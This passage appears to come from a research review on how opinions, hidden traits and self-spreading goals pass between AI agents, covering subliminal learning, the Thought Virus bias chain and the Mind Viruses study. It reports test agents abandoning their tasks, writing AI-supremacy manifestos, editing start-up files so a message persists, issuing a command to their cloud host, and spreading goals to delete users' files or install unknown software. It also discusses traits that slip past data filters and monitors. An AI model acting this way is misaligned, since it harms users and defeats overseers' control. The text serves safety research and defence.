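Mehdizadeh and Hilbert also put 100 Gemini agents on networks and asked them this question about financial benefits. When 80% began with "no", the group agreed in every run, usually within about five rounds. When 80% began with "yes", fully connected groups never reached agreement. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert say this is because "yes" is harder to turn into "no", but their own thresholds suggest the opposite. On this question, it took 55% dissent to turn a "yes" into a "no" and 95% to turn a "no" into a "yes", so an 80% majority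 is enough to turn a "yes" but not a "no".

### Role-played people pushed to extremes

In these experiments, the agents saw only their peers' short answers or the share of peers who held a view. In *AI Agents are Vulnerable to Radicalization*, Seckin, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) had one agent, the influencer, argue with another, the target, for 30 turns. Both ran on Llama 3.1 8B. The target played one of 3,309 people, whose age, religion, politics and other traits came from respondents to a large American survey. The influencer first found a belief important to this person, and the target picked an unimportant one from a list, such as that mountains are more inspiring than beaches. The influencer then tried to make the target more extreme about one of the two. In control conversations, it discussed the same belief neutrally.

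Every five turns, the target rated the belief's importance and its own warmth towards supporters and opponents. It also stated how much money and time it would give to the cause, and whether it would support a violent protest or go to war for it. Answers became more extreme than in the control conversations on every measure, although support for violent protest rose only slightly, and only after about ten turns. To compare the two kinds of belief, Seckin and colleagues subtracted the control result from the result for each kind, then took the difference between the two. Reinforcing an important belief had the larger effect on every measure.

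The change extended to related beliefs, while the unimportant belief stayed comparatively stable. Seckin and colleagues take this as a sign that the agent's beliefs form a connected structure. But some of the related beliefs nearly paraphrased the ones they were paired with. For instance, "Satisfying jobs make a big difference to overall well-being" was paired with "Meaningful work is essential for mental health and happiness". An agent that becomes more enthusiastic about the first would probably endorse the second too.

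The targets were playing characters, which makes it harder to tell what changed. A model playing someone with strong feelings about the outdoors may continue the conversation as that character would and offer to fight for the cause. Some targets dropped the role and said they were neutral AIs without feelings or money. The results held when the researchers removed those answers, and two other open models behaved similarly. The results varied with the wording of the question about war.

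*Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics* measures whether a model will attempt harmful persuasion at all, which avoids relying on simulated targets. Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026) tested newer models in *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*. OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude models almost never complied on extreme topics, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost any request. An attacker who wants to use a model as an influencer may therefore need to choose it carefully, but doesn't necessarily have to break its safeguards.

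### One cooperative agent among others

Influence can also make agents behave better. In *You Only Align Once*, Hsing, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained one agent to persuade its teammates to cooperate, and called the result alignment propagation. They used the Red-Black Game, in which two teams of five choose between cooperation and betrayal over ten rounds. In an ordinary round, each team gains 3 points if both cooperate and loses 3 if both betray. If only one betrays, it gains 6 and the other loses 6. Three rounds count for more, which makes betrayal more tempting. Before each vote, teammates take turns giving their reasons.

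The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-14B on cooperative arguments written by a larger model, Kimi-K2. In scenarios not included in the training, a team of untrained Qwen agents cooperated in 24.8% of rounds. Replacing one of them with a trained "seed" agent raised the rate to 62.2%, and replacing five raised it to 95.6%. A Qwen seed also raised cooperation among Llama 3.1 8B agents, from about 65% to 92%. Prompting Kimi-K2 to be cooperative worked less well than using the trained seed.

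The seed also votes, so not all of the 37-point gain comes from persuasion. When the seed could state its vote but not argue for it, the team cooperated in 38% of rounds. In another control, one agent trained on general reasoning instead of cooperation raised the rate to 41%. By either comparison, the cooperative arguments account for a little over 20 points. A public-goods game gives a cleaner measure, because it has no majority vote and the researchers counted only what untrained agents contributed. Their contributions rose from 58.5 to 65.8 with one seed and to 73.4 with four.

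Some of the effect remained after the seeds left. In teams that had reached stable cooperation with one seed, cooperation fell from 92.6% to 64.3% when an untrained agent replaced the seed. Cooperation lasted best in stories with an obvious moral reason for it, such as sharing vaccines in a pandemic. The remaining agents could still see the previous round's outcome, so they may have been responding to a record of successful cooperation rather than to a new norm.

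Bigger teams were easier to influence. A single seed brought teams of 10 or 15 to at least 98% cooperation, in five runs per scenario. Every teammate hears the seed's argument in the same round, and those who are persuaded can repeat it to others. None of the teammates had instructions to recruit, unlike agents with the self-spreading goals discussed in the next sections.

Cooperation spread much less when agents met in pairs. In Sugarscape, a simulated world where 100 agents trade sugar and spice to survive, a fully trained population completed 91.5% of trades, compared with 21.6% for an untrained one. The training carried over to a new setting, but this result doesn't show cooperation spreading, because every agent in the first population was already trained. Untrained agents completed 38% of trades with one another when half the population was trained, compared with about 35% when none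 was. Late in the simulation, the rate was 55% with half the population trained, 10% with a fifth trained and 18% with none trained. Untrained agents whose early trades failed tended to become more self-interested, and the few cooperative partners they met came too late or too rarely to change that.

Hsing and colleagues also trained an agent to argue for betrayal. Placed among untrained Llama agents, it cut the cooperation rate from 62% to 13%, while a cooperative Llama seed had raised the rate to 97%. The same kind of training and conversation could therefore spread either behaviour, but some values are harder to spread than others. Gemma groups returned to renewable energy after heavy pressure, and Qwen agents quickly dropped their neighbours' enthusiasm for social power. In both cases, the model's existing leaning kept the change from lasting. When a model has only a weak leaning, the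 outcome depends more on who argues first and how many agents can hear them.

Hsing and colleagues warn that spreading cooperation isn't good if the shared norm is bad. For example, agents that sell for competing companies could cooperate by keeping prices high.

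## Traits that pass through text unrelated to them

The agents in the previous section changed after reading votes or arguments about the topic, but a model can also acquire a trait from text that never mentions it, such as a list of numbers. Cloud, Le and colleagues described this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. Their study appeared in *Nature* in April 2026, and Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026) presented it as a reason for more thorough safety checks.

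### From a list of numbers to a love of owls

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) repeated the procedure, which has four steps, in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. Researchers first give a teacher model a system prompt telling it that it loves cats, and ask it to continue sequences such as 378, 232, 489, 550. Software then discards every reply that contains anything except three-digit numbers and separators. Next, the researchers fine-tune a student, a fresh copy of the same model, on the remaining sequences. The student never receives the system prompt. Finally, they ask the student for its favourite animal in 50 different wordings.

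In the original study, which used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models, students of an owl-loving teacher named owls over 60% of the time, compared with about 12% without such a teacher, according to Particle.news' *Nature Study Finds ‘Subliminal Learning’ Lets LLMs Inherit Hidden Traits*. Nief and colleagues found similar effects in a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, which mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers before training. After training on a wolf-loving teacher's numbers under its usual system prompt, it mentioned wolves in up to 50.4% of its answers under that same prompt.

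Harmful traits can pass the same way. Nature Asia's Japanese summary describes a test with a misaligned teacher, meaning one that behaves in ways its developers would not want. Its students produced harmful output even though the researchers had removed numbers with negative associations from the data. The effect also appeared when the teacher wrote code or simple mathematical reasoning instead of number sequences.

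### Why one training step passes on a trait

Cloud and colleagues proved that a student model that starts from the same weights as its teacher tends to become more like the teacher, whatever text passes between them. Zhang and Chen restate the core of the proof in *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026). Both models start with the weights θ₀. The teacher's training then moves its weights to θ₀ + εΔ, where Δ is the direction of the change and ε is a small positive number that sets its size.

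For a given input, a model outputs a list of numbers, such as a score for each possible next word. The Jacobian *J*, measured at θ₀, is a table of how much each output changes when each weight changes slightly. The teacher's outputs therefore differ from the student's by about ε*J*Δ.

The student now takes one training step to reduce half the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's. The learning rate η sets the size of the step, and *J*ᵀ, which is *J* with its rows and columns swapped, converts the difference in outputs into changes in the weights. The student's weights move by about:

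η*J*ᵀ(ε*J*Δ) = ηε*J*ᵀ*J*Δ

Multiplying this movement by Δ, entry by entry, and adding up the results shows whether the student moved in the teacher's direction:

Δ · ηε*J*ᵀ*J*Δ = ηε‖*J*Δ‖²

The term ‖*J*Δ‖² is a squared length, so it is never negative. The first step therefore can't take the student in the opposite direction to the teacher, even if the input has nothing to do with what the teacher learned.

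In a toy example, a model has two weights, *a* and *b*, both starting at 0. Its fondness for owls depends only on *a*, and the number it writes is *a* + *b*. Training makes the teacher fonder of owls by raising *a* to 0.1, so the teacher now writes 0.1. Training a student to write 0.1, with a learning rate of 0.5, raises both its weights by 0.05 because they affect the number equally. The student now writes the same number as the teacher and has half the teacher's fondness for owls.

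If the number depended only on *b*, the teacher's change would not affect what it wrote (*J*Δ would be zero in the formula), and nothing would pass to the student. Now suppose the student is a different model that writes *b* − *a*. To write 0.1, it lowers *a* by 0.05, which weakens its preference for owls. The guarantee needs a shared start because the weights must have the same effect in both models.

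The result covers only one small training step, while real training takes thousands, and the student's Jacobian changes along the way. A positive product also doesn't ensure that the student acquires the trait, since the student may pick up other parts of the teacher's change. The formula assumes plain gradient descent, but developers usually train language models with Adam, an optimizer that scales each weight's step separately and can make the product negative. The formula also assumes that the teacher's weights have changed, but a teacher given only a system prompt keeps its original weights.

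Zhang and Chen tested some of these limits in small networks that classify pictures. They trained a teacher to recognise handwritten digits, then trained a student to match six extra outputs of the teacher on random noise. *J*Δ was large here, and the student came to recognise digits almost as well as the teacher. When they increased the teacher's learning rate, the student first improved and then got worse, because the teacher moved too far for the approximation to hold.

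In another test, the teacher had learned to confuse trousers with sandals, and the student matched only the teacher's answers about digits. A narrow, fully connected network passed on about 41% of the confusion, while a convolutional network, which processes a picture in small patches, passed on almost none. How much of a hidden trait gets through therefore depends on whether the trait affects the outputs that the student copies.

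### When teacher and student are different models

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) explains how this works when the teacher's trait comes only from a system prompt. Researchers can make a model cheerful or fond of cats by adding a fixed list of numbers, called a steering vector, to the intermediate values the model computes as it reads. Blank and colleagues found that the cat prompt acts much like a steering vector, and that the student learns a similar vector from the numbers the teacher writes.

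They tested this by intervening on both the teacher and the student. When they removed the vector from the teacher as it wrote the numbers, students acquired almost none of the preference. When they undid the change along the student's own vector after training, over half of its new preference disappeared. Preferences for four animals whose vectors had no effect on the model's answers also did not pass to students.

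The same vector that makes a model talk about cats also has arbitrary side effects on which numbers it favours, and these side effects differ between models. When Blank and colleagues added a trait's vector to OLMo, a model from the Allen Institute for AI, it became worse at predicting the numbers produced by a Qwen teacher with the same trait. Training an OLMo student on Qwen's numbers would therefore not push it towards learning that vector.

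Skills follow a similar pattern. *Beyond Owls* (2026) trained a copy of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B to count letters, then fine-tuned students on text it had written. In one version, a student from the same base model reached 59.8% accuracy on the task, a gain of 32.5 percentage points. A control student trained on the base model's answers scored 26.6%. A student built on Nvidia's Nemotron scored 9.5%, compared with 9.3% for its control, although Nemotron reached 80.9% when trained directly on letter counting.

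Traits can also pass between models that don't share a base model. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, used Pythia, a family of small models with versions that have different random starting weights and different orders of training data. They varied the training settings over many runs and counted how often a student preferred the target animal more strongly than every control student did. The last row of the table covers pairs of Pythia and OLMo models.

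| Teacher and student | Runs that beat every control | Median rise in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same random start, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different random start, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different architecture | 14% | 2.5 points |

The medians exclude unsuccessful runs, so a typical attempt between different models would achieve even less. The Pythia models in the table's first four rows are also tiny by current standards, with only 160 million weights. Still, the counts are far higher than chance would produce, so different starting weights weaken the effect but don't eliminate it.

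Traits cross between model families more easily in ordinary prose. *Subliminal Learning Across Models* reports that positive feelings about Catholicism, the United Kingdom and Stalin transferred through normal-looking text. According to *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer et al., 2026), later investigators found faint traces of the preference in such text, which people and language models could often spot by reading it. So the student may be learning from meaning after all, which would explain why it doesn't need to share the teacher's base model.

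### How the training method changes the result

Nief and colleagues concluded that subliminal learning is an artifact of low-rank adaptation (LoRA) rather than a general property of models. Most experiments use LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that takes little compute. It leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small add-on to them. The add-on's rank determines how many independent directions of change it allows. Nief and colleagues found that traits transferred most at a middle rank and not at all when they trained all the weights.

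Feng and colleagues repeated the comparison with the best learning rate for each rank. The peak disappeared, and transfer fell steadily as the rank rose. After training on about 25,800 number sequences from a cat-loving teacher, a student with a rank-1 add-on answered "cat" 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a student with all its weights trained. But larger datasets strengthened the effect, and Tang and colleagues obtained it in a Pythia model with all weights trained and without the Adam optimizer. Calling the effect an artifact is therefore too strong, though training a small add-on, as many developers do to save compute, seems to be the method most prone to it.

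How often a student shows the trait also depends heavily on the system prompt. Nief and colleagues trained one Qwen student under a system prompt that called it ChatGPT. The student mentioned wolves in 97.9% of answers under that prompt, 13.0% with no system prompt and 0.9% under Qwen's usual one. It still had the trait, but someone who tested it only under Qwen's usual prompt would have missed it.

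Another limit is the amount of text required. Published demonstrations typically need tens of thousands of examples, as Chen, Ding and colleagues (2026) note in *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data*. A developer who trains on another model's output can easily exceed that, but a few stray messages in a training set probably wouldn't be enough to pass on a trait.

### Thought Virus: a bias that travels through messages

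Subliminal learning changes the student's weights, so it doesn't happen when agents only talk to one another. *Thought Virus* (Weckbecker, Müller and colleagues, presented at ICML 2026) tested whether a hidden bias can also spread through prompts and messages alone.

Weckbecker and colleagues' method relies on unexpected links between numbers and other subjects. For example, with a system prompt stating that it loves the number 613, Qwen2.5-7B becomes more likely to name the lion as its favourite animal. They tried all 1,000 three-digit numbers and, for each of ten animals, kept the ten numbers that most increased the model's chance of naming that animal.

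They then arranged six copies of the model in a chain. The first agent had a system prompt with an instruction to love the number, and a user asked it to make sure everyone mentioned the number often and enthusiastically. The other five had a neutral prompt with an instruction to form their own opinions. The first agent replied and wrote an instruction for the second, which wrote to the third, and so on. After 20 such conversations per number, the researchers asked the agents for their favourite animal. They excluded conversations in which the target animal had come up, which were fewer than 1% of the total.

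Talking about any number can change a model's answers, so the experiment included the same conversations with ten random numbers. The table shows how many times more often agents named the animal after conversations about a number linked to it than after conversations about a random number, averaged over the ten linked numbers.

| Animal | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 | Agent 4 | Agent 5 | Agent 6 |
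|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lion | 20.2 | 6.3 | 5.0 | 3.3 | 2.0 | 2.1 |
| Orangutan | 79.4 | 8.4 | 3.0 | 2.2 | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| Kangaroo | 5.6 | 5.7 | 3.7 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 1.8 |
| Penguin | 3.4 | 1.8 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.1 | 1.0 |

The bias generally weakened with each step along the chain. It was still statistically significant for six of the ten animals at the fourth agent and for three at the sixth. Results were similar in a second topology, where replies also travelled back up the chain to the first agent.

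These multiples can make a small effect look large. With the most effective number, the first agent named the lion 1,386 times as often as a model that had had no conversation. No rate can exceed 100%, so that model named the lion at most 0.07% of the time. The sixth agent named it 9.4 times as often as that model, which is still less than 0.7% of the time.

Weckbecker and colleagues also looked for effects on truthfulness, using a chain of three agents and 684 questions from TruthfulQA, the test of common misconceptions. They compared the ten numbers that had made the model most accurate with the ten that had made it least accurate. After the conversations, the average accuracy gap between the two sets was 1.0 percentage point for the first agent, 0.6 for the second and 0.4 for the third. The differences were statistically significant, but the third agent's gap amounts to about three questions.

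The conversation itself lowered accuracy more than the choice of numbers did. Accuracy was 78.7% with a neutral prompt and no conversation, while the third agent averaged 73.8% after the "deceitful" numbers and 74.2% after the "truthful" ones. An instruction to be evil lowered accuracy to 63.4%, a far larger drop than any hidden number caused.

The link between a number and an animal is specific to each model. In a mixed team, an agent built on another model might pass on enthusiasm for 613 without becoming more likely to prefer lions. A copy of the original model that later read the agent's messages could still pick up the bias towards lions. The enthusiasm for the number is visible in the messages, and only its link to the animal is hidden. By contrast, *Mind Viruses* (2026) studies cases in which agents openly persuade one another to adopt the goal itself.

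### What filters and other defences can catch

A filter for meaning removes text that mentions or hints at a trait. It can catch a teacher model's writing about owls, but a list of random-looking numbers contains no such text to remove. Filtering can also fail on prose. In some of the experiments that Feng and colleagues describe, a language model was told which subject to look for and instructed to flag even subtle signs of a preference, yet student models trained on the remaining answers still acquired that preference.

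Scrambling the data prevents the transfer of traits in some cases. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) cites earlier findings that shuffling the numbers or paraphrasing the data destroys the signal. But when Tang and colleagues replaced a teacher's numbers with random draws that preserved only the frequency of each number, 40% to 92% of the transfer survived in Pythia and 5% to 36% in OLMo. Paraphrasing also doesn't help if the biased teacher writes the paraphrases. In *You Didn’t Have to Say It like That* (2026), Gisler, He and Qiu found subliminal learning from such paraphrases even when they were faithful.

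Feng and colleagues found that regularization, which limits how far training can change a model, made the transfer stronger, though it might be expected to block side effects. When training penalized large weight changes, students acquired a bias that they barely picked up without the penalties. One possible reason is that a general preference for cats is a simpler way to fit the numbers than memorizing thousands of sequences.

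The evidence for using a different base model is better, at least for number sequences and the letter-counting skill. But the developer needs to know which model wrote the training text, and web pages seldom include that information. A different base model would also protect less against prose whose meaning hints at the trait.

Another approach is to examine the student after training. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026) studied models that handle both images and text. When an image generator used the student to interpret requests, a preference the student had learned from numbers also changed the pictures. Their "weight lens" identified the trait of nearly every student from its weights alone, including traits that did not show up in the pictures. The method has not yet been shown to work on traits more complex than a favourite subject.

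Behavioural checks need to use more than one prompt and include indirect questions. Feng and colleagues noticed that many student models answered "Qwen" when asked for a favourite animal in one word, but mentioned the teacher's animal in stories and everyday answers.

Weckbecker and colleagues claim that *Thought Virus* evades both paraphrasing and monitoring, but they tested neither, and nobody has tried any of these measures against it. Paraphrasing might well fail, because a reworded message about loving 613 still contains 613. A monitor that searches for mentions of lions would find nothing, but one that flags agents for praising an irrelevant number to other agents should detect these messages easily.

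## Goals that agents persuade each other to adopt and pass on

An agent can be persuaded of something without trying to persuade anyone else. In the experiment by Seckin and colleagues, the target pledged more time and money to a cause but had nobody to recruit. A belief can spread much further if the agents that adopt it also try to convert others. In *Mind Viruses*, published in August 2026, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues studied goals that spread this way. Two of the four authors work at Anthropic, and the other two were in its fellowship programme.

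The researchers define a mind virus as an idea or goal that spreads through a group of agents because it leads the agents that adopt it to pass it on. It may also change their behavior in other ways. If an agent becomes concerned about whales and recruits other agents to the cause, the recruiting makes the cause a mind virus. The researchers call the concern for whales its content.

Some earlier attacks also fit this definition, but they copy themselves differently. In some, software saves every incoming message to a shared memory and later feeds it to other agents, so no agent has to be convinced. In others, a string of characters makes any model that reads it repeat the string, leaving the agent unable to do anything else. The hidden bias that Weckbecker and colleagues studied passes from one agent to another without either noticing. Papadopoulos and colleagues wanted goals that agents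 spread openly, by persuading one another in ordinary language.

The researchers found such goals with an automated search. A language model repeatedly rewrote candidate seeds, the texts given to the first agent, and they kept those that spread best. The results therefore show what engineered goals can do, but give little evidence of how often such goals would arise by themselves.

### A coding team with one recruiter

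In the first setting, six agents ran for 30 turns each. Five worked on a shared programming project. They took tasks from a queue, ran commands, edited files, sent private messages and kept individual memory files. The sixth had the seed in its system prompt and could only send messages, so it had to persuade the others to act for it.

The researchers compared two topologies, or patterns of who can message whom. In one, the seeded agent could write to all five teammates. In the other, it could write to only one teammate, so the goal could reach the other four only through that teammate.

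They tested two ideologies they considered benign: concern for whales and for the welfare of AI systems. They also tested two harmful ones: the global dominance of one country (China, the United States or Germany) and the supremacy of AI systems over humans.

At the end, the software warned each of the five agents that its context was about to be erased and gave it one more turn to write down what mattered to it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then scored the memory files from 0 to 3, and only a 3 counted as adoption. An agent that only retold a story about whales scored 1. To score 3, it had to add something of its own, such as a plan to protect whales. This test is stricter than checking whether an agent forwards a message, but it depends on agents using their memory files. DeepSeek V3.2 failed to write to its file in the AI welfare runs, apparently because it wasn't capable enough, so it would have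 counted as a non-adopter whatever it told its teammates.

The goal of AI supremacy spread in teams of Gemini 3 Flash, Qwen 3.5 32B and DeepSeek V3.2, but teams of Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 resisted it. The other models all adopted AI welfare to some extent, and Haiku and Gemini both adopted the cause of whales.

Adopting a goal changed what the agents did. In one run, Haiku agents wrote code for translating whale calls and planned to contact whale researchers, but had no email. In a run where the goal was AI supremacy, Gemini agents abandoned their tasks, wrote manifestos and changed start-up files so the message would keep appearing. One also sent a command to the cloud service that hosted the test environment, but agents went that far in only one of 20 runs. Agents more often discussed converting or "purging" teammates that hadn't joined, sometimes without the seeded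 agent taking part. None of this caused harm outside the test.

These results are better evidence that one agent can persuade many than that a goal can spread from agent to agent. When the seeded agent can write to everyone, the whole team can adopt the goal without any recruit persuading anyone. Adoption was low when the goal had to pass through an intermediary, mostly because it didn't pass from the first recruit to the next agent. This may be partly because the search had selected seeds in fully connected teams, where recruits didn't need to pass the goal on.

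Some of the interest in AI welfare may also have a shared origin. In a later part of the study, agents built on Claude and Gemini models talked freely without a seed and tended to discuss consciousness and continuity. A seed about the rights of AI systems would build on that tendency, whereas a programming team is less likely to bring up whales unprompted.

### A chain of brief meetings

The second setting tested whether a goal could keep spreading after the first agent was gone. Each agent had its own isolated computer, and the software connected agents in pairs for ten turns each. Afterwards, the software erased the context of any agent that had adopted the goal, so the goal could survive only in that agent's files. It then restarted the agent and connected it to new agents that had not encountered the goal.

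The two most important files were an ordinary memory file, initially empty, and a "soul file", which describes the agent's character and gives it instructions. The agent can edit the soul file, which the software loads into the system prompt at the start of every session. The researchers took this design from OpenClaw, a popular program for running autonomous agents. They usually started new agents with OpenClaw's default text, which tells them to be helpful and careful with users' data.

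Besides ideologies, the researchers tested single-action goals. The mildest was to create a file advertising an invented cryptocurrency. The others were to secretly label a user's programming files, delete files from the user's home folder, and install a program from an unknown source. A judge model checked whether each new agent had carried out the action and saved instructions to pass it on. For all four actions, the search found seeds that spread among both Haiku and Gemini agents. A goal of stealing secrets had some success with Gemini but failed with Haiku.

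The table shows the outcomes for the four actions. The last two columns separate failures by the agent that already had the goal from failures by the new agent, including refusals. The last row adds up to 99% because of rounding.

| Where the first agent in a pair kept the goal | Goal passed on | That agent failed to spread it | The new agent failed to adopt it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeded agent, in its soul file | 61% | 1% | 38% |
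| Later adopter, in its soul file | 55% | 23% | 22% |
| Later adopter, in another file | 17% | 68% | 14% |

A goal in the soul file is part of the agent's instructions when it wakes up. If the goal is in another file, the agent may not open it, or may read it and dismiss the instructions as somebody's notes. This seems to explain most of the gap between 55% and 17% in the table. When the first agent tried to spread the goal, the new agent adopted it about 71% of the time in the second row and 55% in the third. Where an agent kept the goal therefore had more effect on whether it tried to recruit others than on how well it persuaded them.

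The seeded agent had an advantage because its soul file contained only the goal. Later adopters usually added the goal to the default text, which gave them other things to do. Transmission rates dropped after the first hop, then stayed fairly steady.

### When a goal spreads and when it dies out

Suppose each adopter meets *c* agents that have never heard of the goal and passes it on to each with probability *p*. One adopter then produces *cp* new adopters on average. After *n* generations, the expected size of the newest generation is:

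(*cp*)ⁿ

This grows only if *cp* is greater than 1, so each adopter needs more than 1/*p* new contacts. The formula in the first section, (1 + *p*)ⁿ, could never shrink because it assumed that every adopter kept telling one new agent per round.

If *p*, the chance that a contact adopts the goal, is 0.55, each adopter needs more than 1.8 new contacts for the number of new adopters to grow with each generation. If a single agent starts with the goal and every adopter has four new contacts, each generation is 2.2 times as large as the last, and the tenth has about 2,700 agents. If *p* is 0.17, four contacts make each generation only 0.68 times as large as the last, and growth would take at least six.

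Small changes in *p* compound quickly. Of the later adopters in the chain, 88% kept the goal in the soul file and 12% kept it elsewhere, so their average rate was about 50%. If each agent had four contacts, each generation would then be twice as large as the last, and the tenth would have about 1,000 agents instead of 2,700.

Averages also hide the role of luck. With *p* at 0.55 and two contacts per adopter, the expected number grows by 10% per generation, but a goal that starts with one agent will probably die out. If *q* is the chance that it does, each contact must either fail to adopt the goal, with probability 0.45, or adopt it and start a line of adopters that itself dies out, with probability 0.55*q*. This has to happen for both contacts:

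*q* = (0.45 + 0.55*q*)²

The smaller solution is 0.67, so the goal dies out about two times in three. With four contacts the chance is only about 5%.

Several assumptions behind these numbers would fail in practice, including that adopters always meet new agents. After ten generations of growth by a factor of 2.2, there would be nearly 4,900 adopters in total, including the first. In a network of 5,000 agents, adopters would run out of new agents well before then. On sparse networks this happens sooner, because adopters keep meeting the agents that recruited them.

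Another is that *p* is the same for every agent. If half of an adopter's contacts use a model that always refuses, the growth factor falls from 2.2 to 1.1. The 55% rate also comes from conversations between pairs of agents that the software had connected and that mostly had nothing else to do. Agents in real systems may exchange one message and never interact again.

The chance of adoption can also depend on how many others have already adopted the idea, as it did in Banerjee and Moghaddas's experiments. In that case, no single *p* describes the spread. Near the tipping point, the same claim under the same conditions sometimes reached most of the group and sometimes reached few agents, so an average would describe neither outcome. However, the agents in those experiments saw only a count of endorsements, while in the chain one partner could persuade an agent through conversation.

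Finally, the formula treats the goal as unchanged at every hop.

### How the content changes on the way

The researchers first ran the ideological seeds from the coding team through the chain for up to ten hops. Seeds for AI supremacy and German dominance failed to persuade even the first new agent, and the whale seeds rarely lasted more than a few hops. Seeds for AI welfare, Chinese dominance and American dominance reached the tenth hop. The researchers then asked the agents questions designed to reveal the ideology, such as how to shut down a group of outdated AI agents. The answers showed little of the ideology, and generally less as the chain went on.

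These agents still recruited others, but often passed on only a small or distorted part of the original message. A new search, this time in the chain itself, found ideological seeds that mostly kept their content, although none of the harmful ones spread among Haiku agents. Many other candidates lost their ideology over longer chains. A message about American dominance turned into concern for the stability of the agents' hardware and operating system. A call for AI rights shrank to the idea that each agent should treat the next as real. A message about AI supremacy softened into a plan to wait until humans had decided what they wanted.

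The researchers give two reasons for the drift. Agents retold the message in their own words and tended to make it more acceptable to themselves. They also mixed it with the default text in their soul files, which made AI supremacy sound helpful. Transmission rates didn't fall as the ideology scores did, so counting the agents that pass something on can greatly overstate how widely the original idea has spread.

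Agents tended to copy the more stable ideological seeds word for word, which also kept the action goals stable. Exact copying might make a goal easier to detect, since a monitor could search many agents' files for the same passage.

Copying errors can also make a goal spread better. The researchers ran each of the four action goals for 20 hops, with 20 conversations per hop, keeping only the soul file between meetings. Two goals stayed close to the original text and two accumulated changes. When they tested the surviving versions of the changed goals in 50 new conversations each, some spread better than the originals. With 50 conversations, a measured rate near 55% has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, and picking the best of several versions tends to overstate how well it spreads. Still, the chain favours versions that spread better, because only goals that get passed on reach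 the next hop.

Many of the seeds dealt with consciousness, the persistence of memory, resonance or science-fiction networks, whatever cause they promoted. The researchers attribute these themes mainly to Kimi K2.5, the model that wrote the seeds, because most of the themes were about as common in newly written seeds as in those that had survived the search. Consciousness or persistence appeared in 96% of the new seeds and 99% of the survivors, and resonance in 29% and 22%. Other models tended to write about similar themes, with Llama 3.3 as the main exception. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Co-Authored Study Finds AI 'Mind Viruses' That Spread Between Agents* reported that content drifted towards these themes as it spread, which suggested that they were easier to transmit, but drift doesn't explain why they were already common in new seeds.

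The themes may still have helped ideas spread somewhat. When the researchers removed the themes, harmful ideologies spread less on average, although one spread better. In Gemma and Qwen, adding a steering vector for the themes made agents more likely to contact others about an interest they already had. But the researchers derived the vector by comparing seeds with and without the themes, and the seeds with the themes may also have urged agents more strongly to spread the message.

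### Agents with nothing else to do

The researchers varied the agents' circumstances in the chain to see what made the action goals spread. Agents whose soul file said only that their character was not yet defined adopted goals more often than agents with the default text. An agent without instructions has little reason to reject a confident message about what it should do next. But giving an agent a colourful character didn't reliably protect it, as one told to behave like a pirate accepted a goal in pirate language.

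Giving agents programming tasks reduced the spread, mainly by keeping agents that had already adopted a goal from passing it on. When such an agent next started up, it found unfinished work in its files and did that instead of recruiting others. The tasks did less to prevent agents from adopting a goal in the first place, and an agent that adopted one might still have carried out the harmful action before returning to its work.

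Trust also affected how much goals spread. When the opening prompt described the conversation as part of a social network for agents, new agents became more suspicious and goals spread much less.

Models differed widely in how well they resisted. Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted completely. Even when the researchers put the seed in its soul file, it deleted the text and warned the other agent. A search aimed at Sonnet also failed to find a seed that spread. Gemini 3.1 Pro was also very resistant, but less so when its character was undefined.

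GPT-5.4, which had resisted AI supremacy in the coding team, was about as susceptible to the action goals as the much smaller Haiku. So resistance to a harmful ideology doesn't guarantee resistance to a harmful action that a message presents as routine maintenance. The low rates for some other models may understate their susceptibility, because the researchers optimised the seeds for Haiku and Gemini 3 Flash.

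### Warnings as a defence

The most effective defence was a short paragraph added to the default soul file. It warned that some agents carried self-spreading ideas, and told the agent to refuse any request that it was also asked to pass on. The researchers used the first version they generated, without refining it. The paragraph stopped all the action goals from spreading in the chain.

They then searched for seeds that could get past the warning in Haiku agents. After 15 generations and more than 150 candidates, none had spread beyond one hop. In a few cases an agent carried out the action but refused to pass the goal on. Warned agents often persuaded the agent that had approached them to remove the goal from its own soul file, so protection could also spread by conversation.

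If the warning works perfectly and agents meet at random, a growth factor of 2.2 means that the number of new adopters starts to fall once more than 1 − 1/2.2, or about 55%, of the agents have the warning. Epidemiologists use the same calculation for vaccination. The figure would be too low for a network where the unprotected agents mostly talk to one another.

The warning worked so well partly because every successful seed the researchers found contained an explicit request to pass it on. A goal that spreads without such a request might not trigger the warning. The hidden bias in *Thought Virus* is close to an example of this. A jailbreak (text that gets a model to ignore its rules) might also override the warning. A warning this broad could also interfere with ordinary teamwork, such as one agent asking another to install a security update and tell the rest of the team.

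### A simulated social network

Papadopoulos and colleagues also tested whether a goal could spread through public posts. They built a private forum that copied the main functions of Moltbook, a forum for agents, and let six agents fill it with posts and comments. A new agent then visited the forum, where the newest post contained the seed. If the agent saved the goal to its files, the researchers erased its context, moved the simulated clock forward two hours and let it return to the forum. Any post it wrote to spread the goal became the seed for the next agent.

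Extensive searches with Haiku and Gemini 3 Flash found some seeds that persuaded the first agent to adopt a goal, but none that spread from that agent to a second. Even harmless seeds shown to agents with an undefined character didn't spread. Other posts competed for the first agent's attention, and when it wrote about the goal, it diluted the message with the philosophical talk that filled the forum.

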